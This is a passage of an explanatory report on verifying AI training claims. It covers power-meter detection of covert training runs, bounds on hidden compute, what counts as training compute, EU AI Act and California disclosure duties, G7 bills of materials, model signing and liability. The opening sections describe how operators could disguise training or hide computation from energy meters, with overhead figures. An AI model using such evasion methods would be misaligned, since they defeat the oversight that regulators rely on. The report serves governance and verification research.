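These are good results for early prototypes, but none of the real tests used more than eight GPUs, and the invented run uses 128. The study of whole data centres relied entirely on simulated power readings. Its main training runs took between about 0.7 and 2 seconds per step. A step takes 3.3 seconds in the invented run and took 28 seconds in Gensyn's training of OPEN-1B, so a detector for real clusters would have to pick up much slower rhythms. Other machines with a regular cycle can also trigger it.

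Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small-scale training by Kimpson's group, the disguise that worked best against the site's meter required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A developer might accept this overhead for a small run, but it would add up quickly for a large one.

### Can a power meter count operations?

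Detecting that training took place doesn't establish how much of it there was. Every operation uses energy, so measuring energy use might put an upper limit on the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work even a perfect meter could not rule out.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. It depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work:

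hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, such as cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is deliberately cautious, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work still hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. The strictest extra checks, which included repeating the declared work under the same operating conditions, lowered the limit to 0.059.

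If these figures also held for the invented cluster, a meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work nearly three times as large as the declared run. With the strictest checks, the undetectable amount would fall to about 15 per cent of the declared run, which would be a useful upper limit, but only for this cluster.

The meter doesn't establish a lower limit either, because pointless calculations also use electricity. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume that the declared work took place, so someone has to check it separately, for example by repeating parts of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both workload classification and the verification of what chips computed as unsolved.

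### What counts as training compute?

Even with perfect records, a verifier would have to decide which computation to include. The rule of thumb, as applied to the invented model, covers a single pass through a fixed collection of text, but modern training often includes other computation.

Reinforcement learning, for example, also uses compute to generate the model's attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, each token used for training requires 26 FLOP per parameter, including 20 for generating attempts. More than three quarters of the compute would then look like ordinary use of the model. Some of the chips might never update any weights, so a detector of weight updates would miss them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) called it unclear how far reinforcement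 learning and synthetic data would shift compute away from pre-training.

Distillation, which transfers abilities from one model to another, raises a similar question. DeepSeek-V3's final training stage took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. In this stage, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from R1, another of its models, but the published costs don't list R1's training.

The choice of rule can greatly change the figure. Suppose that, in the earlier example, DeepSeek-V3 had written the competitor's 20 billion tokens of answers, and the invented developer had included them in its 2 trillion tokens. The developer's own run would still take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Adding the computation that produced the answers would raise this by less than 2 per cent, to about 8.5 × 10²². Including DeepSeek-V3's pre-training as well would raise it to 3.4 × 10²⁴, about 40 times the declared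 amount.

All three totals could be correct, and the attestation's "trainingFLOP" field doesn't show which one the developer means. The developer could separately list the compute used for pre-training, later training, producing training data and discarded runs. A verifier could then ask for bills, logs or transcripts for each entry, though for a competitor's model the verifier would have to rely on what the competitor had published.

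## Who can demand the evidence, and what do the rules require?

How much outsiders can check depends on which records they can get. An auditor can't replay a training transcript if the developer refuses to hand it over, and a regulator needs to receive the bills before it can add them up.

| Outsider | Records it can get | What gives it access |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data, a model card, sometimes the weights | Disclosure laws or the developer's choice |
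| Developers who build on the model | The type and provenance of the training data | The EU's AI Act |
| Business customers | Whatever the seller agrees to provide | A contract |
| Contracted auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A contract, usually with a duty of secrecy |
| The European Commission | Technical documentation, answers to questions, access to the model | The AI Act |
| Parties to a lawsuit | Documents and data relevant to the dispute | Court orders |

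Annex XII of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build it into their own systems. This includes the type and provenance of the training data, but not the data itself. The insurer in the earlier example might be entitled to this information, since it wants to build the model into a customer-service system.

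Other buyers have to negotiate for evidence. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that a European company worried about privacy could ask for attestations, certificates or an outside assessment instead of full details of the data's sources. A buyer could also write a specific test into the contract, such as an audit that repeats 26 randomly chosen segments of the hypothetical training run, which would cost about $6,000.

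A court can order a developer to produce its records, but someone has to sue first. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's side search training data on computers it had set up for the purpose, far more access than a customer normally gets. A membership test that is too unreliable to prove anything might still help an author's lawyers argue for such a search.

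### What the EU makes developers publish

The AI Act's duties depend partly on training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model counts as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ FLOP. The invented model, at 8.4 × 10²², is just below that threshold, and training on another 400 billion tokens would put it above. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Developers calculate their models' training compute themselves.

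Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. It covers all stages of training, but the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the developer names each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
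- For data licensed from rights holders, it only confirms that it has licences and ticks the types of data.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- For websites it scraped, it lists the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

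If a large developer scraped 2 million domains, it could leave 1.8 million of them off the form, probably including a novelist's personal website. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The form also asks for the amount of text only in broad ranges, so a developer that trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would tick "1 billion to 10 trillion".

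Two entries are relevant to completeness claims. In the first, a developer that modified a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name that model. In the second, a developer must name any such model it used to generate answers for training. The instructions exclude models that only clean or enrich the data, which resolves part of the ambiguity in "otherInputs: none". However, a developer that started from its own unreleased model doesn't have to name it under the first entry.

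Developers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027, and they may declare gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover.

The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which is not made public. It covers the training process, the computation used, where the data came from, and how the developer selected and filtered the data. Developers must supply the documentation when the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, asks for it. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk.

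### Does anyone have to check the summary?

No provision requires anyone to verify the summary against the training data. The European Commission's *Recital 108* page reproduces the Act's explanation that the AI Office should monitor whether developers have published a summary, but should do so "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data" for copyright compliance.

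A recital explains a law but can't by itself cancel a power that one of the law's articles grants, and this recital concerns only copyright. But the European Commission interprets it more broadly in its notice. Under that notice, the AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly but may not check whether specific content was used. An author who wants to know whether the corpus contained her novel would have to try mediation or the courts. The Office could still investigate other entries, such as an undeclared base model.

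The Commission has had these investigative powers since 2 August 2026. It may request the technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office may evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations.

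The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. With the weights, an expert could test whether the model derives from another one. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off its logging, so that the developer can't see which passages an expert is testing. When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

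The regulation's list of possible forms of access doesn't include training data or checkpoints. The list is open-ended, but it concerns access to the model, and a developer could argue that the corpus isn't part of the model. The Commission would probably have a stronger legal case if it requested the corpus or the transcript under Article 91 as information necessary to assess compliance.

The Act requires developers to describe their training but not to keep the checkpoints, seeds and data order that an auditor would need to repeat it, so these records may be gone by the time of an audit. Summaries would be much easier to check if developers had to commit to digests of these records during the run and store the records for a few years.

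### Disclosure in California

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and when the developer collected the data. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information.

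The law doesn't require evidence or assign anyone to check the summaries. It also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have to rely on general laws, such as the state's unfair competition law.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued shortly before the law took effect. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. The trade-secret argument matters for stronger rules too. If a summary reveals too much, a law that made developers hand over the datasets would be even harder to defend, unless only a trusted inspector or a zero-knowledge proof system had access to them.

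Another California law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an outside audit of training records.

These Californian laws and the EU's summary requirement make developers disclose information. A developer complies by making a true statement, even if nobody else can verify it. A duty to prove would also require the developer to provide something an outsider can test, such as a transcript or a hardware report. The Commission can demand evidence in individual cases, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to provide it routinely.

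### Bills of materials

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. Government cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote them with the European Commission. Ten of the fields they list describe datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Other fields cover a model's hash, its training techniques and the models it derives from.

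The table compares these fields with the EU rules for the seven assertions in the invented attestation.

| Assertion | EU public summary | EU technical documentation | G7 bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the signed file | Model name and version | Architecture and number of parameters | Hash of the weights |
| Code commit | Nothing | Training process and main design choices | Training techniques and software libraries |
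| Dataset digest | Names of large public datasets | Type and provenance of the data | Hash of each dataset |
| Nothing else | Sources from all training stages, often in general terms | Description of the data used | No field declares the list complete |
| Random starting weights | Any model on the EU market that the developer modified | Training process | Models it derives from |
| 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Computation and training time | Nothing |
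| No medical records | General types of content | Main characteristics and filtering methods | Content and sensitivity of each dataset |

None of the G7 fields requires evidence beyond what the author enters. The author doesn't have to be the developer, so an outside company could write and sign a bill of materials using only what the developer told it.

One of the more useful fields is the "generation context", which states whether the author wrote the document before, during or after the build. A customer could use it to tell a record made during training in January from one an engineer reconstructed in June. But the author fills in this field too, and the whole list is voluntary.

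Friedman and Leiserson consider this a serious weakness. They argue that the G7 document's list of "minimum elements" can't serve as a minimum if it isn't mandatory. They also count 48 fields in the document and find some too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

Their own proposal starts with details that a company can usually supply, including a dataset's name, version, supplier, licence, sensitivity and digest. It puts the data's original sources, country of origin and processing history in a separate group that needs more work. These are among the facts an author or a privacy regulator would most want to know. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial developers treat them as trade secrets.

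They recommend keeping such fields on the form and making companies record missing information as a "known unknown". This makes omissions visible, though it doesn't prove anything about the training. A buyer who reads "data origin: not disclosed" can demand an explanation or choose another model, but may not notice if the line is absent.

### Who signs, and what do they sign?

NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, so adoption of signing is easiest to measure there. CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this at scale. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group*, a one-page overview from the group behind the signing format, announces version 1.0 but gives no number of users. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of public models that are signed.

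CoSAI distinguishes three levels of maturity. At the first, developers sign the finished model. At the second, signatures also link the model to the models and datasets it depends on. At the third, signed attestations describe how the developer made the model, and customers' software can check them against a policy. NVIDIA's signatures on its published models meet the first level but don't provide the training record that the third requires. In September 2025, the signing library didn't support provenance attestations.

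No major developer appears to publish a signed, detailed training history for its leading models. Gensyn's OPEN-1B comes much closer to what an auditor needs because its data is public and every training step has a digest, but it is a small research model. To do the same, the companies with the most widely used models would have to reveal data that is far more valuable, and neither the EU's summary nor AB 2013 requires a signature.

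Bills of materials are at a similarly early stage. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce them internally, and of at least two open-source projects for creating them. They report growing commercial interest but don't say how many AI models have a completed bill of materials.

### Why a false statement is still risky

A developer may have to answer for a claim later even if nobody tests it technically. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act or giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, even through negligence. A developer that declared "no medical records" after a careless search therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying it believed the claim.

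The earlier rule that lying is unprofitable if p × L > G also shows how well such a fine deters lying. Suppose a false statement in the public summary is worth €10 million to a developer with a turnover of €2 billion. The maximum fine is €60 million, so the fine alone deters the lie if the probability of exposure and punishment is above 17 per cent. For a developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so the probability must exceed 67 per cent. Both figures assume the maximum fine, but the Commission must keep fines proportionate and may impose much less, in which case the probability would have to be higher. Lost customers and damages would add to L.

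Article 101 doesn't automatically apply to a voluntary attestation on a model hub. A contract in which the developer guarantees the seven assertions would protect the insurer better. With a suitable guarantee, the insurer only has to show that an assertion was false and caused it a loss, not that the developer lied. But if the insurer downloads the model under a common open-source licence, the licence probably disclaims all guarantees. The insurer might still have a claim for fraud, though it would generally have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

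Liability also affects how much a signature should change the insurer's mind. The earlier figure of 89 per cent for "no medical records" assumed the developer would sign a false claim half the time. If the threat of damages reduces this to one time in ten, the signature raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If liability also makes an honest developer so cautious that it signs a true claim only 80 per cent of the time, the figure is still 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how liability can make a signature better evidence without any change to the cryptography.

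Friedman and Leiserson rely partly on this effect. They suggest that customers and governments could require AI companies to track their datasets internally and attest that they do, with contract law and laws on false claims as a safeguard. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered, so an engineer who saw undeclared data go into a model has a financial reason to report it.

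Friedman and Leiserson point out that this works only if the requirements are clear enough. A developer could defend the vague entry "otherInputs: none" by reading it narrowly. Signing the statement "no training batch contained text generated by another company's model" would leave it much less room to argue, and the engineers who prepared the batches would know what to look for.
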